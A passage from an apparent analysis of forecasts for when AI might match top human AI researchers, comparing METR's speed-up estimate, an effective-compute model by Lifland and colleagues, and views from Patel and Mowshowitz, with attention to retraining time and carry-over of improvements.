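The simple extensions leave out the effect of further automation, so they could be too slow. The full model includes this effect, but METR's result had just shown that the model was wrong about the present. The model's date also gets later if the speed-up due to AI was 1.2 in May, because growth since then is slower than in many of the runs that match November alone. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because of the urgency. They warn that the modeling may contain errors but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

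The summary of these methods lists neither retraining time nor carry-over as a separate limit. The data partly account for both. If METR's estimate reflects the progress of Anthropic's actual models, it includes the weeks spent on training and the ideas that failed at full size. A forecast that extends the recent trend assumes that these losses will stay about the same relative to progress. They could instead grow or shrink, depending on whether companies shorten their training runs and whether AI agents come to rely more on small experiments.

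The group's full model depends more directly on improvements carrying over. It sets its milestones in effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software, so doubling efficiency counts the same as doubling the number of chips. As with Anthropic's compute multipliers, this equivalence holds only if the training method works equally well in the next full-size model.

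Patel is a little more cautious about the final outcome. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the recent updates but worries that some people are treating the fastest scenario as the expected one.

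These forecasts agree partly because they draw on the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the biggest influence on their update, and Patel uses it as evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz thinks people should have changed their views months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about their own progress. If Anthropic's pace turned out to be unusual or temporary, several of the forecasts would have to change.

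The earliest date in the table, February 2027, also leaves very little time for retraining. Lifland and colleagues published on November 10, about three months before that date, and Davidson gave three months as the length of a single leading training run. A superhuman researcher that arrived by then would almost certainly have to come from a model already in training, or from fine-tuning and better scaffolds for an existing one. By the end of 2027, a company could complete four such runs in a row, and each could use what the previous model had discovered.
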